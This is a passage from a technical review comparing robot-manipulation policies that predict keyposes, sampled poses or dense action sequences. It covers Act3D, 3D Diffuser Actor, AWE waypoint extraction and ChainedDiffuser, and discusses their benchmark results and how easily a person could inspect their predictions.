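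Act3D uses 10,000 points at run time. If these are split equally among the rounds, neighbouring points are typically about 7 cm apart in the first round, 9 mm in the second and 2 mm in the third. Filling the whole cube at the final spacing would take about 100 million points.

Act3D scores each ghost point by relating it to the objects around it. A pretrained CLIP network extracts features from each camera image, and the depth readings give these features 3D positions. Each ghost point attends to the features, and its score is the inner product of the resulting vector with a query vector that represents the target.

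Ghost points don't exchange information with each other, so the policy can use more of them at run time than the 1,000 it had in training. In a test on five tasks with a separate policy for each, the extra points raised success from 93.2% to 98.1%. Dropping the third round lowered it to 93.6%. Success fell much more, to 55.4%, when the attention layers were given absolute positions instead of the distances and directions between points.

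Act3D handles rotation more crudely than position. It outputs a single quaternion, four numbers that encode a rotation, and is trained with squared error on those numbers. A gripper can grasp a square block equally well at 0 or 90 degrees, but if the demonstrations contain both, the squared error is lowest near 45 degrees, the worst angle for the grasp. PerAct divides rotation into bins, so it can give both angles a high score and select one.

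A person can look at Act3D's scores for alternative positions but gets only one guess for the rotation. The position scores are also sparse far from the chosen point, with only one about every 7 cm, so a small object that ranked second might have just one or two scored points near it.

Gervet and colleagues report an average of 65.0% on the 18 tasks. Their test differed from PerAct's in its object models, success conditions, episodes and limit on the number of keyposes.

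### Turning noise into a pose

Ke, Gkanatsios and Fragkiadaki (2024), in *3D Diffuser Actor*, kept Act3D's way of placing image features in space but replaced the scoring with diffusion, a method best known from image generators. In training, software adds random noise to a demonstrated pose, and the network learns to predict the noise. The noisy pose at step i is

xᵢ = √ᾱᵢ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) · ε,

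where x₀ is the demonstrated pose and ε is the noise. The number ᾱᵢ is close to 1 at the first steps, where the pose has barely changed, and close to 0 at the last, where almost nothing of it remains.

At run time, the policy works backwards from a random pose, repeatedly estimating the noise in it and removing a little. Drawings of these steps would show a gripper starting at a random place and angle, then moving and turning until it fitted the drawer handle.

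Three numbers represent the position, and six represent the rotation by describing two directions fixed to the gripper. Six is more than a rotation requires, but this avoids the sudden jumps in shorter encodings, such as from 180 to −180 degrees. Position and rotation have different noise schedules because the schedule that worked for position didn't cover the possible rotations well. A separate yes-or-no output gives the gripper state. The paper's definition of an action doesn't include a collision flag.

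Each noise estimate depends on both the current position and the current rotation. If the position moves towards block A, the next correction to the rotation can account for that, so the two should end up matching the same block.

The network treats the noisy gripper pose as one more item in the scene, with its own location. The attention between two items q and k depends on

xqᵀ M(pq − pk) xk,

where xq and xk are their features, pq and pk are their positions, and M is a matrix that depends only on the offset between them. If the drawer and the gripper both move 10 cm to the left, the offset is the same, and so is the correction. PerAct had to learn this from shifted copies of the demonstrations. With absolute positions, 3D Diffuser Actor's average on the 18 tasks fell from 81.3% to 71.3%. A version that used flat image features without placing them in space scored 47.0%.

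3D Diffuser Actor can produce sparse or dense output. On RLBench, it predicts only the next keypose, and a planner moves the arm there. CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, has no planner, so the policy outputs a trajectory, a sequence of poses leading towards the next keypose. Each CALVIN test gives the robot five instructions in a row, in a setting that didn't appear in training. 3D Diffuser Actor completed an average of 3.35 instructions before failing, compared with 3.06 for the best earlier method.

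CALVIN's demonstrations come from people moving the arm freely, so similar scenes lead to different movements. ChainedDiffuser, which uses Act3D to predict its keyposes, completed an average of only 0.84 instructions. Ke and colleagues attribute this to Act3D's single deterministic prediction, which works poorly with such varied demonstrations.

They also taught a real arm 12 tasks from 15 demonstrations each. Several of the tasks could be done correctly in more than one way. In one, the arm had to put either of two toy ducks into either of two bowls, and it succeeded in all ten attempts. Its success rate across the 12 tasks was 70%, but no other policy was tested on them.

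### A score map or a handful of samples

3D Diffuser Actor's network estimates the noise in one particular pose. It doesn't compare all the places the gripper could go, so there is no score map. Each run samples one complete pose and doesn't show what other poses the policy might have produced.

To see the alternatives, a person has to run the policy repeatedly from different noise and plot all the results. Suppose the policy reaches for the left block 80% of the time and the right block 20%. Ten samples would all miss the right block about 11% of the time. A person would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an option that comes up 5% of the time. Software can compute samples in parallel, but Ke and colleagues already list speed as a weakness of their method. PerAct, by contrast, scores every voxel in a single pass, including those it would almost never choose.

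Sampled poses have an advantage over score maps because each one includes a rotation. A bright spot on a score map shows where the gripper might go but not at what angle. PerAct computes one set of rotation scores for the whole scene, and RVT-2 predicts the rotation only at the position it has chosen. If twenty sampled grippers were drawn around two blocks, a viewer could see which angle goes with which block.

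When a policy samples its poses, the robot has to execute the exact sample that the person saw. If the software draws a new sample for execution, the person may approve the left block and watch the arm reach for the right one. With PerAct, running the network again on the same observation should give the same pose.

### The scores side by side

These are the published success rates on the 18 tasks, with two individual tasks for comparison:

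| Policy | How it finds the position | All 18 tasks | Open drawer | Insert peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct | Scores every voxel | 49.4% | 88.0% | 5.6% |
| RVT | Combines five heatmaps | 62.9% | 71.2% | 11.2% |
| Act3D | Scores sampled points in three rounds | 65.0% | 93.0% | 27.0% |
| RVT-2 | Combines three heatmaps, zooms in, repeats | 81.4% | 74.0% | 40.0% |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | Removes noise from a random pose | 81.3% | 89.6% | 65.6% |

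Act3D's figures come from its own version of the test. When Ke and colleagues retrained Act3D under PerAct's conditions, it averaged 63.2%, close to RVT's average, and its drawer score fell to 78.4%.

RVT-2 and 3D Diffuser Actor are effectively tied on average, since luck alone could move an average over 450 test episodes by a point or two. 3D Diffuser Actor is well ahead at inserting the peg, while RVT-2 leads at stacking cups, by 69% to 47.2%. Part of the lead on the peg may come from image resolution rather than diffusion, because 3D Diffuser Actor used 256 × 256 pixel images and RVT-2 used 128 × 128. In Act3D's tests, doubling the resolution from 256 to 512 raised success at inserting the peg from 29% to 47%.

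### Where the benchmark stands in 2026

By August 2026, heatmap policies had passed 90%. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeVLA++*, report 90.5% for their 2025 policy, BridgeVLA, and 93.7% for its successor. Like RVT-2, both predict a heatmap for each of three orthographic pictures, then make a second, zoomed-in pass. The main difference is that their network is a pretrained vision-language model that first learned to draw heatmaps over named objects in 120,000 images.

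BridgeVLA inserted the peg 91.2% of the time and opened the drawer 99.2% of the time. BridgeVLA++ raised the peg score to 99.2%. It stores the point cloud from the start of the episode, before the arm blocks the view, and redraws it at the same zoom as the current close-up. When the gripper and the object it holds hide the target, the network can still use the earlier view. This should work best when the target stays still, as a fixed peg usually does.

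Hanging cups on a rack is probably the hardest remaining task in the published comparison of BridgeVLA and RVT-2. BridgeVLA succeeded 58.4% of the time and RVT-2 38%.

Li and colleagues list SAM2Act, another 2025 policy, at 86.8%. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) got 84.1% when they reproduced it in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*. Their own policy, SEEK, builds on SAM2Act and scored 84.7%. That is 0.6 points above their reproduction, but the two SAM2Act figures differ by 2.7 points, so the 18 tasks don't show that SEEK is better.

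SEEK was designed to add memory, which the standard tasks hardly test. Shi and colleagues built 15 new tasks on RLBench in which the current view isn't enough, such as pressing a button a given number of times. SEEK averaged 62.9% on them, compared with 42.9% for RVT-2. It stores each past heatmap with the image features it came from, so the network has a record of where the gripper was sent and how the scene looked.

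All of these policies still predict keyposes, partly because each episode is limited to 25 predictions. A policy issuing single commands at 50 steps a second would reach that limit in half a second.

The memory tasks provide a rare comparison between keypose policies and general-purpose vision-language-action models, which usually output dense actions. The best of the general-purpose models, GR00T-N1.7, averaged 26.4%, while plain RVT reached 35.7% without memory. But the demonstrations were again scripted, which suits keypose policies, and the two groups differ in much more than their action format.

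*Hi3R-VLA*, from November 2026, predicts the next two keyposes at once, using only the front camera. It was tested on a different set of ten tasks, so its scores can't be used to rank it against the other policies. A display could show a person both poses, one step further ahead than with PerAct. The second pose is provisional, because the policy makes a new prediction as soon as the arm reaches the first.

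## The case for extracting waypoints automatically

The policies described so far all learn from keyframes that a rule picks from the demonstrations. Most of these rules rely on events, such as the gripper closing, and some tasks have few such events. *H-VLA* (2026), which describes a vision-language-action model, takes its training poses from gripper changes and the end of each recording. It lists tasks where this fails, such as pouring water and opening a drawer. The gripper doesn't change state during a pour, so the rule selects no poses there, and opening a drawer also depends mostly on how the arm moves. PerAct's rule uses pauses as well, but people don't always pause at the moments that matter.

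In 2023, Shi and colleagues proposed choosing waypoints from the shape of the motion alone, ignoring events. If the arm moved in a nearly straight line, a simple controller can reproduce the movement from its two endpoints, so the policy doesn't need to learn anything in between. Their method, Automatic Waypoint Extraction (AWE), adds waypoints only where the path bends. It uses the arm's recorded positions, with no camera images, labels or information about objects.

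### The fewest waypoints within a budget

AWE rebuilds a demonstration by joining its waypoints with straight lines, then measures the worst error:

L(τ̂, τ) = max over x in τ of [ min over x̂ in τ̂ of ℓ(x, x̂) ]

Here τ is the recorded path, τ̂ is the rebuilt one, and ℓ is the distance between two states of the arm. The inner minimum is the distance from a recorded state x to the nearest point on the rebuilt path, and the outer maximum is the largest of these distances over all recorded states. Shi and colleagues chose the maximum because an average could stay low even if the rebuilt path missed the one spot the gripper had to reach.

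AWE then solves

minimise |W| subject to L(f(W), τ) ≤ η,

where |W| is the number of waypoints, f joins them with straight lines, and η is the error budget, the largest deviation allowed. Each waypoint must be a state that the arm visited in the recording.

A recursive dynamic programme finds the answer:

1. Join the two ends of the recording with a straight line. If every recorded state is within η of the line, keep just the two ends.
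2. Otherwise, try every state in between as a place to split the recording.
3. Solve both halves in the same way, and keep the split that gives the fewest waypoints in total.

The same segment appears in many splits, so the programme stores each result for reuse. Labelling one recording of a simple lifting task took 0.8 seconds on average.

When the states are end-effector poses, ℓ adds the position error to the rotation error, so a single error budget covers both. For two-armed robots, Shi and colleagues used joint angles instead. A segment then counts as straight if all the joints turn in fixed proportion to one another, even if the gripper follows a curve.

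### A corner and a small press

Suppose a gripper moves straight down from (0, 10) to (0, 0), then sideways to (10, 0), with distances in centimetres. During the sideways move, it dips 0.4 cm at (5, 0) to press a button, then comes straight back up.

A straight line between the two endpoints misses the corner by 10/√2 = 7.07 cm. Splitting the path at the corner removes all error from the first leg and leaves only a 0.4 cm error at the press on the second. This is below the error threshold η = 0.5, so AWE stops at three waypoints. A robot following them would pass over the button without pressing it.

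With η = 0.3, leaving out the press would exceed the error budget, so AWE adds a fourth waypoint. This waypoint can't be at the bottom of the press, because a line from the corner to the bottom would pass almost 0.4 cm below the point where the press began, which also exceeds the budget. It can be partway down, at any depth from 0.1 to 0.3 cm. The resulting press is shallower than the demonstrator's, so the button might not click. This happens because AWE minimises the number of waypoints and doesn't try to reduce error that is already within the budget.

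*Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes AWE as using the Douglas–Peucker algorithm, a classic method for simplifying curves. The two are related, but Douglas–Peucker always splits at the farthest point, while AWE tries every split. At η = 0.3, Douglas–Peucker would keep the two endpoints, the corner, the bottom of the press, and the points where the press starts and ends. The robot would have six waypoints instead of four, but it would press the button all the way.

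AWE's loss also ignores time. Holding the button down for two seconds would add 100 frames in the same place to a recording at 50 steps a second, but it wouldn't change the waypoints. The loss also ignores the order of positions within a segment. If the demonstrator wipes back and forth along a straight line, every recorded position lies on that line, so AWE could reduce several wipes to one. PerAct's rule would probably do better in both cases, because the arm has to stop for a moment whenever it reverses.

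### Training on the waypoints

AWE only prepares the data, so it works with many kinds of policy. It labels every recorded frame with the next waypoint, much as PerAct labels the frames between keyframes. The policy then learns to predict that waypoint instead of the next small movement.

The arm moves straight to each waypoint without a motion planner, following the demonstrated path around obstacles to within the error budget. Waypoints are farther apart than the original commands, so the controller needs more time to reach them. In a coffee-making task, Shi and colleagues lengthened each control step from 0.02 to 0.1 seconds.

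The new labels can conflict. Suppose one demonstrator presses the button 0.6 cm down and another presses it 0.4 cm. With η = 0.5, only the first recording gets a waypoint at the button. For a gripper at the corner, the next waypoint is about 5 cm along in the first recording and 10 cm along in the second. A network trained with squared error would learn to predict the average, 7.5 cm, where neither person pressed anything.

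Shi and colleagues saw this effect when they trained two versions of a policy. The version that could represent up to five separate answers improved with AWE, while the version that gave a single answer, trained with squared error, got worse.

### Results with and without AWE

The main tests combined AWE with ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a dense policy for two-armed robots. Each simulated dataset had 50 demonstrations, recorded by a script or by people operating the arms remotely. Shi and colleagues trained each policy three times and gave it 50 attempts after each training run. They also tested three tasks on real arms.

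| Task | Demonstrations | ACT | ACT with AWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a cube between arms (simulated) | Scripted | 86% | 99% |
| Pass a cube between arms (simulated) | Human | 50% | 71% |
| Fit a peg into a socket (simulated) | Scripted | 32% | 57% |
| Fit a peg into a socket (simulated) | Human | 20% | 30% |
| Hand over a screwdriver (real) | Human | 84% | 92% |
| Tear off a paper towel and cover a spill (real) | Human | 92% | 96% |
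| Load a coffee machine (real) | Human | 36% | 64% |

The gains are consistent, but AWE wasn't the only change. Shi and colleagues also halved ACT's action chunks from 100 to 50, and they took ACT's simulated scores from its original paper instead of running it again.

The real-robot scores are all multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts per task. If so, AWE succeeded one more time than ACT on the paper-towel task, two more times on the screwdriver task and seven more times on the coffee task, so only the coffee result is convincing on its own. ACT sometimes gripped the coffee pod awkwardly at the start, and its later predictions got worse until it failed to insert the pod. AWE gripped the pod more accurately.

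On RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks with human demonstrations, AWE helped most when there was little data. Shi and colleagues tested it with Diffusion Policy, which generates action chunks by diffusion. On the task of placing a square nut over a peg, AWE raised success from 44.3% to 62.3% with 30 demonstrations and from 82.0% to 91.7% with 100. With 200 demonstrations, success was 95.0% without AWE and 94.7% with it. On the task of moving a can between bins, AWE raised success by 8 points with 30 demonstrations and made no difference with 200. Shorter sequences seem to make up for missing data, and they stop helping once there is enough of it.

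AWE needs no rule about events, but someone still has to set the budget. Shi and colleagues suggest aiming for about one waypoint per eight recorded steps. They used η = 0.01 for most of the two-armed tasks and 0.008 for coffee, which needs more precision. In a test on the can task, too tight a budget lowered success slightly, and too loose a budget lowered it more.

### Replaying the demonstrations

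Shi and colleagues also compared AWE with simpler rules. They extracted waypoints from all 200 human recordings of RoboMimic's lifting task, once with AWE, once at fixed intervals, and once with a rule like PerAct's. They then reset the simulated scene to its starting state and had the arm follow the waypoints without a policy. The arm completed the task more consistently with AWE's waypoints than with either alternative.

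This shows that the waypoints preserve enough of the motion to lift a cube, and that near-stops in human recordings summarise the path poorly. It is limited evidence against PerAct's rule, because the researchers adjusted the rules to produce about as many waypoints as AWE, whereas PerAct uses a handful of poses and a planner to connect them. Replay also favours waypoints that reproduce the path closely, which is what AWE optimises. The experiment didn't test which waypoints are easiest for a policy to predict from images.

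### Too many waypoints to check

AWE shortened the simulated two-armed demonstrations, which were 400 to 500 steps long, by a factor of 7 to 10. That leaves roughly 40 to 70 waypoints for eight to ten seconds of movement, or five to seven a second, which is far too many for a person to approve one by one. By comparison, PerAct averages three keyposes for the whole task of opening a drawer.

The arm doesn't necessarily go to the predicted waypoints either. In the ACT experiments, the policy made a new prediction at every time step and averaged it with earlier ones, so the arm could head for a target that wasn't in any single prediction.

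It's also hard to tell what a waypoint is for. A bend in the path may come from a grasp, a detour around a cup or a shaky hand. *Single-Shot Learning of Stable Dynamical Systems for Long-Horizon Manipulation Tasks* (St-Aubin, Abyaneh and Lin, 2024) similarly notes that AWE usually marks an abrupt movement as a waypoint, whether the demonstrator intended it or it came from noise.

Clusters of waypoints in a drawing of the whole path could still show a viewer roughly where the delicate work happens. Shi and colleagues argue that people move less directly during difficult parts of a task, so waypoints gather there, and tightening the error budget adds more in the same places.

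It is hard to tell from the waypoints whether a task succeeded, because a gripper that closes just beside a handle follows almost the same path as one that grasps it. In *SOLVE*, Li and colleagues also compressed 13,144 failed recordings from DROID, a collection of remotely operated arm movements. In the failures, 88.9% of the gripper's travel lay on straight segments longer than 5 cm, compared with 91.3% in the successes.

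### Bringing events back

St-Aubin and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their method splits a recording wherever the gripper opens or closes, then runs AWE separately on each part. The gripper events become subgoals that the robot must reach accurately, while the path between them can be approximate. One 230-step recording of putting a ketchup bottle in a drawer became 25 waypoints. Only three of these were subgoals, so a person could check just those three.

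Many researchers still use events alone. *Tether* (2026) takes its waypoints from the frames where the gripper opens or closes, although it reports that other extraction methods also work. *Next-Manip* (2026) uses changes in the gripper command together with the starts and stops of arm motion. It also keeps the frame just before each event, to record the scene before it changed.

A vision-language model can identify events that don't involve the gripper opening or closing. *Keypose Exploration* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) gives such a model frames from one demonstration and asks what happens and roughly when. The model reports events such as a grasp, an object leaving the table, or a held object touching its target. Its timing is often a little off, so a second program moves each event to a matching change in the recorded motion. For instance, it moves a grasp to the frame in which the gripper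 starts to close. The program then applies the same sequence of events to the other demonstrations of the task.

These keyposes have names, which makes them much easier to check than bends. If a pose is labeled "nut touches peg", a person can check whether the nut would be touching the peg.

Lu and colleagues used the keyposes to guide a diffusion policy on two RoboMimic tasks. It succeeded 100% of the time with the can and 84.2% with the square nut, compared with 98.7% and 86.2% for an ordinary diffusion policy. This suggests that the labels did no harm, but the results are weak evidence that they were right, since the ordinary policy did about as well without them. The extraction method isn't fully automatic. It needs a smoothing window and speed thresholds for each task, and it assumes that every demonstrator performs the same steps in the same order, without retries. Lu and colleagues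 add that pushing, wiping and pouring may have no single pose that captures the action.

Waypoints can also come from a video of a person's hand. *VIEW* (Jonnavittula, Parekh and Losey, 2024) tracks the hand with a depth camera and simplifies its path, often from over 300 points to three or four. Its algorithm compares each recorded point with where the simplified movement would be at the same moment, so unlike AWE it takes timing into account. A separate detector finds when the hand is touching an object.

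Three or four waypoints are easy to inspect, but at first they are nearly always wrong. A hand and a gripper hold things differently, and depth measurements are noisy, so the robot might miss the object entirely. It has to search around the grasp waypoint until it can pick the object up, then correct the later waypoints. For standard tasks such as moving an object, this took fewer than 20 attempts and under half an hour.

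### Finding where precision matters

AWE applies the same budget to the whole recording. If a task needs great precision at one moment, the budget has to be tight everywhere, which removes much of the benefit. Shi and colleagues suggested automatically finding the moments that need precision. Most later work on this problem has instead aimed to make robots faster by speeding up only the parts that don't need care.

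In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) look for moments when demonstrators have little choice about what to do. They first train a policy on the original recordings, then sample many actions from it at each frame. If the samples vary widely, they treat the movement as casual and speed it up a lot. If the samples are nearly the same, they assume the movement needs precision and speed it up less.

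Guo and colleagues compared DemoSpeedup with a modified AWE that tolerated less error where the samples agreed. With ACT, the modified AWE passed the cube 63% of the time, compared with 72% at the original speed and 81% for DemoSpeedup. This isn't a fair test of AWE as published, because they ran the modified version at the normal control rate, without the extra time AWE needs to reach its waypoints. Just doubling the speed of every demonstration gave 80%, so on this task most of the gain didn't depend on finding the moments that need precision.

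They also tried a rule that used simulator data to mark the moments just before and after any two objects touched or separated. With ACT, it inserted the peg 15% of the time, compared with 22% for DemoSpeedup on the same data. One explanation is that some careful movements involve no change in contact. For example, after putting a plate in a rack, a robot has to withdraw its gripper slowly to avoid knocking the plate over.

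Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TSD*, look for agreement between demonstrations without training a policy first. They line up the demonstrations in time and measure how closely the gripper positions cluster at each moment. They also use Douglas–Peucker to find bends in the path, but keep only those where the arm turns while moving fast, because the path's shape doesn't show the arm's speed.

Recordings can agree closely even where the task needs no precision. In Zhao and colleagues' book-fetching task, they cluster tightly at the beginning and end because the arm always starts and finishes in the same place. *ESPADA* (2025) describes a similar problem with repetitive approach movements, so it uses the meaning of the task to identify the phases that need precision. In a real kitchenware task with the same speed-up settings, it succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 1 of 20 for DemoSpeedup.

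The opposite mistake is also possible. *VOLT* (2026), which uses vision and language to divide up recordings, gives the example of a robot carrying a tower of blocks. The path is simple, but the robot has to move slowly or the tower may collapse. A method that looks only for bends in the path and gripper events would miss the need to move slowly.

Yang and colleagues' method picks frames so that each step between them contains about the same combined amount of movement and acceleration. It drops most frames from a long pause, which has very little of either, and keeps more from the slowdown before a delicate placement, because deceleration counts as acceleration. On three real tasks, this improved success by about 25% over keeping every third frame.

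### Whose bends are they?

A path can also bend because of how the demonstrator happened to move. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Keypose or Dense?*, using a simulated cube-stacking task. They kept the task the same but made scripted demonstrations increasingly irregular by changing the speed and adding pauses and detours of up to 8 cm. They then trained policies to predict either dense actions, AWE-style waypoints, or the pose at the end of each stage, such as the lift.

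With a limit of 200 steps, dense policies succeeded 80.2% of the time when trained on clean demonstrations, but only 47.5% when trained on the most irregular ones. Policies that used stage endpoints extracted from the same irregular recordings succeeded 85.8% of the time. Their advantage over dense policies was 34.4 percentage points larger with the most irregular demonstrations than with clean ones. For AWE-style waypoints, the advantage grew by only 12.1 points, and when the limit was 400 steps, it grew by 2.2 points, which was inconclusive.

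This is probably because a detour changes the path's shape but not where the stage ends. AWE ignores a pause but places waypoints along a detour. Ge and colleagues used a simplified version based only on positions, with a budget of 0.5 mm, and they note that this isn't a test of AWE as published. A looser budget probably wouldn't have solved the problem, because any budget large enough to remove an 8 cm detour would also remove most of the task.

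Even in the most irregular recordings, their procedure placed 98.2% of the stage endpoints within 5 mm and 2 degrees of the scripted expert's poses. But it relied on the number and order of the stages and the size of the cube, and AWE was designed to work without that kind of hand-written task knowledge.

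## The case for predicting the motion as well as the endpoint

A keypose records where a movement should end but not how the demonstrator got there. Omitting the path helped in Ge and colleagues' experiment, where it contained pauses and detours, but in other tasks the robot has to follow the right path.

When a hinged box lid 30 cm deep opens by 90 degrees, its front edge follows a quarter circle around the hinge. A gripper that holds the edge and moves in a straight line to the final pose would come within 21.2 cm of the hinge, which is 8.8 cm closer than the rigid lid allows. The fingers would slip off, or the arm would strain against the hinge, even though the keyposes at both ends were correct.

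Two more keyposes along the arc would cut the largest gap to about 1 cm. But the usual keyframe rule wouldn't select them, because the gripper stays closed and nothing makes the arm pause halfway.

### Learning every command

Dense policies avoid the problem by learning the whole movement. ACT and Diffusion Policy established this approach in 2023. They train on recordings as they are, so nobody has to decide which frames matter.

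Many current VLAs generate their action chunks by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. An early example is π0, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2024. The network looks at a noisy chunk a and predicts which way to change it. The policy then repeats the update

a ← a + δ · v(a, τ, o),

where v is the predicted direction, o is the observation, and τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished chunk. With δ = 0.1, this takes ten updates. Flow matching doesn't require a VLA (3D FlowMatch Actor, a successor to 3D Diffuser Actor, also uses it), and VLAs don't have to be purely dense, as H-VLA's use of keyposes shows.

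A dense policy can express an arc as easily as a straight line. Its commands also encode timing, so it can learn a quick flick or a slow withdrawal from demonstrations.

Dense policies also need no motion planner. Xian, Gkanatsios and colleagues point out in *ChainedDiffuser* (2023) that planning around obstacles on a real robot requires an accurate model of the scene. Simulated datasets can provide labels for the collision flag, but human demonstrations usually don't.

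Predicting the motion can also let the robot react sooner when something goes wrong. PerAct gets new images only after each movement, so if the drawer handle slips out of the fingers early in the pull, the arm finishes the pull with nothing in its grip. A dense policy can detect the slip at its next prediction, which comes sooner if the robot executes less of each chunk before predicting again. A policy that executes all 50 commands of a one-second chunk uses no new images during that second.

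People who favour keyposes reply that dense policies need more data and cope badly when things move. Sundaresan, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What's the Move?* with SPHINX, a system that can use both waypoints and dense actions. On some tasks they restricted it to waypoints and compared it with Diffusion Policy. With 50 demonstrations of RoboMimic's square-nut task, SPHINX succeeded 86.5% of the time and Diffusion Policy 44%.

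The demonstrators had recorded these examples by choosing six waypoints in each, which could have favoured SPHINX. But Diffusion Policy did no better when trained on 50 of RoboMimic's ordinary human recordings, scoring 45%.

SPHINX also did much better than Diffusion Policy at opening a real drawer after 20 demonstrations. It opened the drawer in 9 of 10 attempts at heights that weren't in the training data, compared with 4 of 10 for Diffusion Policy. With the cameras in new positions, SPHINX succeeded 9 times and Diffusion Policy once.

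Sparse actions don't fully explain SPHINX's advantage over Diffusion Policy. SPHINX receives a calibrated point cloud, which changes little when a camera moves, while Diffusion Policy receives ordinary images. SPHINX also picks out a relevant point in the cloud, such as one on the drawer handle, and predicts the gripper's position as an offset from it. As with ARM, shortening the task wasn't enough by itself. When Sundaresan and colleagues removed the point selection and predicted waypoints directly, success with the nut fell to 13%, far below Diffusion Policy's.

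### Keeping the keypose and learning the path

ChainedDiffuser takes a middle position. It predicts a keypose, then generates the movement towards it with a learned motion model instead of a planner.

The keypose predictor is Act3D, which has to interpret the instruction and the whole scene.

The second network, the trajectory diffuser, starts with 50 random poses and denoises them together. Its inputs are the scene, the instruction, the gripper's current pose and the predicted keypose. Each denoising step applies

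xₛᵏ⁻¹ = λₖ (xₛᵏ − γₖ · ε(xₛᵏ, k)) + noise,

where xₛᵏ is pose number s on the path at noise level k, ε is the network's estimate of the noise in it, and λₖ and γₖ are fixed numbers for that level. The network also knows each pose's place in the sequence. The 50 poses exchange information at every step, which helps them form one coherent path.

The arm then follows the path at 10 poses a second, with no new observations of the scene until it arrives. The movement takes five seconds if the arm executes one pose per control step. ChainedDiffuser therefore produces curved paths, as dense action prediction does, but without feedback during the movement. Xian and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest generating a new path while the arm is moving.

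ChainedDiffuser splits each training demonstration into segments at the usual pauses and gripper changes, then resamples each segment to 50 poses. Unlike PerAct, it also learns from the movement within each segment. The keypose predictor trains first, and then both networks train together. Because the diffuser's training includes imperfect keyposes, it can learn to recover from some of the predictor's mistakes.

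Xian and colleagues chose ten RLBench tasks that require continuous interaction with an object and ran 100 test episodes of each. They compared ChainedDiffuser with Act3D and a planner, with a diffuser that had no keypose to aim for, and with a version that predicted the path in one step by regression:

| Task | Act3D with planner | Diffuser without keyposes | Act3D with regressed path | ChainedDiffuser |
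|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug charger | 48% | 65% | 95% | 95% |
| Close door | 9% | 21% | 5% | 76% |
| Open box | 9% | 46% | 95% | 96% |
| Open fridge | 19% | 37% | 60% | 68% |
| Take frame off hanger | 66% | 43% | 77% | 85% |
| Open oven | 2% | 16% | 17% | 86% |
| Put books on shelf | 34% | 40% | 68% | 92% |
| Wipe desk | 4% | 34% | 70% | 65% |
| Put cup in cabinet | 0% | 6% | 40% | 68% |
| Take shoes out of box | 19% | 9% | 67% | 78% |
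| Average | 21.0% | 31.7% | 59.6% | 80.9% |

Act3D predicts the keyposes in three of the four columns, so the planner is the most likely cause of most of the low scores in its column. Replacing the planner with even a single regressed path nearly tripled the average score. Regression did badly at opening the oven and closing the door. It also fell well behind on the cup task, where the demonstrations approach the cup and the cabinet in several ways and averaging them may produce a useless path.

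The second column is good evidence for keyposes, although it comes from a paper that criticises planners. Without a keypose to aim for, the diffuser's average fell by 49 points. This version also ran without feedback during the movement, so the result isn't a full test of the dense position.

These tasks were also meant to be hard for planners. On ten other, more ordinary tasks, ChainedDiffuser averaged 95.8%, only two percentage points above InstructRL, the best earlier keypose policy in the comparison. Xian and colleagues themselves write that keyposes and a planner can solve most RLBench tasks reasonably well.

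ChainedDiffuser keeps some of the spatial robustness that people claim for keyposes. Rotating two cameras by 20 to 30 degrees at test time lowered its average success rate on the ordinary tasks from 95.8% to 82.7%. The same change lowered the average for HiveFormer, a keypose policy that works from images with depth, from 88.4% to 62.2%.

On a real arm with one camera, ChainedDiffuser succeeded in 50 of 70 attempts at seven tasks, after training on 10 to 20 demonstrations of each. It pressed a stapler every time and put a mask in a first-aid kit 6 times out of 10. The most common cause of failure was noise in the depth image, which puts the keypose in the wrong place.

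With ChainedDiffuser, a person could check everything they could check with PerAct, and also the route to the keypose. ChainedDiffuser predicts all 50 poses before the arm starts moving, so software could draw both the keypose and the route. This works only because the policy then commits to that route for several seconds. If it responded to every new image, as advocates of dense actions want, the drawing would soon be out of date.

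### A path the joints can follow

ChainedDiffuser's path consists of gripper poses, so other software still has to find joint angles for each one. Ma, Patidar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Hierarchical Diffusion Policy for Kinematics-Aware Multi-Task Robotic Manipulation* that this often fails. If each pose independently has a probability p of having no valid joint angles, a path of T poses fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. With 64 poses and p = 0.5%, that is 27%.

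HDP uses PerAct to predict the keypose but omits the collision flag. A lower-level network, RK-Diffuser, then generates two versions of the path.

The first version of the path is a series of gripper poses. At every denoising step, the software overwrites the first pose with the gripper's current pose and the last with PerAct's keypose, so the path always ends at the keypose. The second version is a series of joint angles, which the arm can follow without inverse kinematics. Its endpoint is harder to set because many sets of joint angles produce the same gripper pose, and this version tends to miss the keypose when used on its own.

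RK-Diffuser combines them by adjusting the joint path until it produces the gripper path:

q ← q − α · ∂‖x − f(q)‖ / ∂q

Here q is the joint path, x is the gripper path, f calculates the gripper poses that q would produce, and α is the size of each adjustment. The final path consists of joint angles and ends close to the keypose.

RK-Diffuser also learns from a score for how direct each demonstrated path was, calculated as the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled. A 40 cm route between points 30 cm apart scores 0.75. At run time the software sets the score to 1, which encourages short paths even though some of the planner-made demonstrations are indirect.

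To test path generation separately, Ma and colleagues gave each method the correct keyposes for 11 RLBench tasks:

| Task | Sampling-based planner | Gripper path only | Joint path only | RK-Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up cup | 95% | 93% | 91% | 98% |
| Open box | 0% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 3% | 15% | 100% |
| Open oven | 0% | 9% | 13% | 75% |
| Average of 11 tasks | 26.8% | 67.2% | 73.6% | 94.5% |

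The planner's 0% on the drawer is misleading. A drawer opens in a straight line, and for this test the team turned off the straight-line paths that RLBench normally tries before it searches at random. With the normal planner and PerAct's own keyposes, the arm opened the drawer 68% of the time. The box is a fairer example, because the normal planner scored 0% there too. The arm regularly grasped the lid, then followed a path outside the hinge's turning radius.

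Inverse kinematics failed in 24.5% of attempts overall and 88% of attempts at the drawer. The low scores for gripper paths also need careful interpretation, because most of these failures came from invalid quaternions in the network's output. A different rotation encoding, such as the six-number one in 3D Diffuser Actor, might prevent some of them without a second path.

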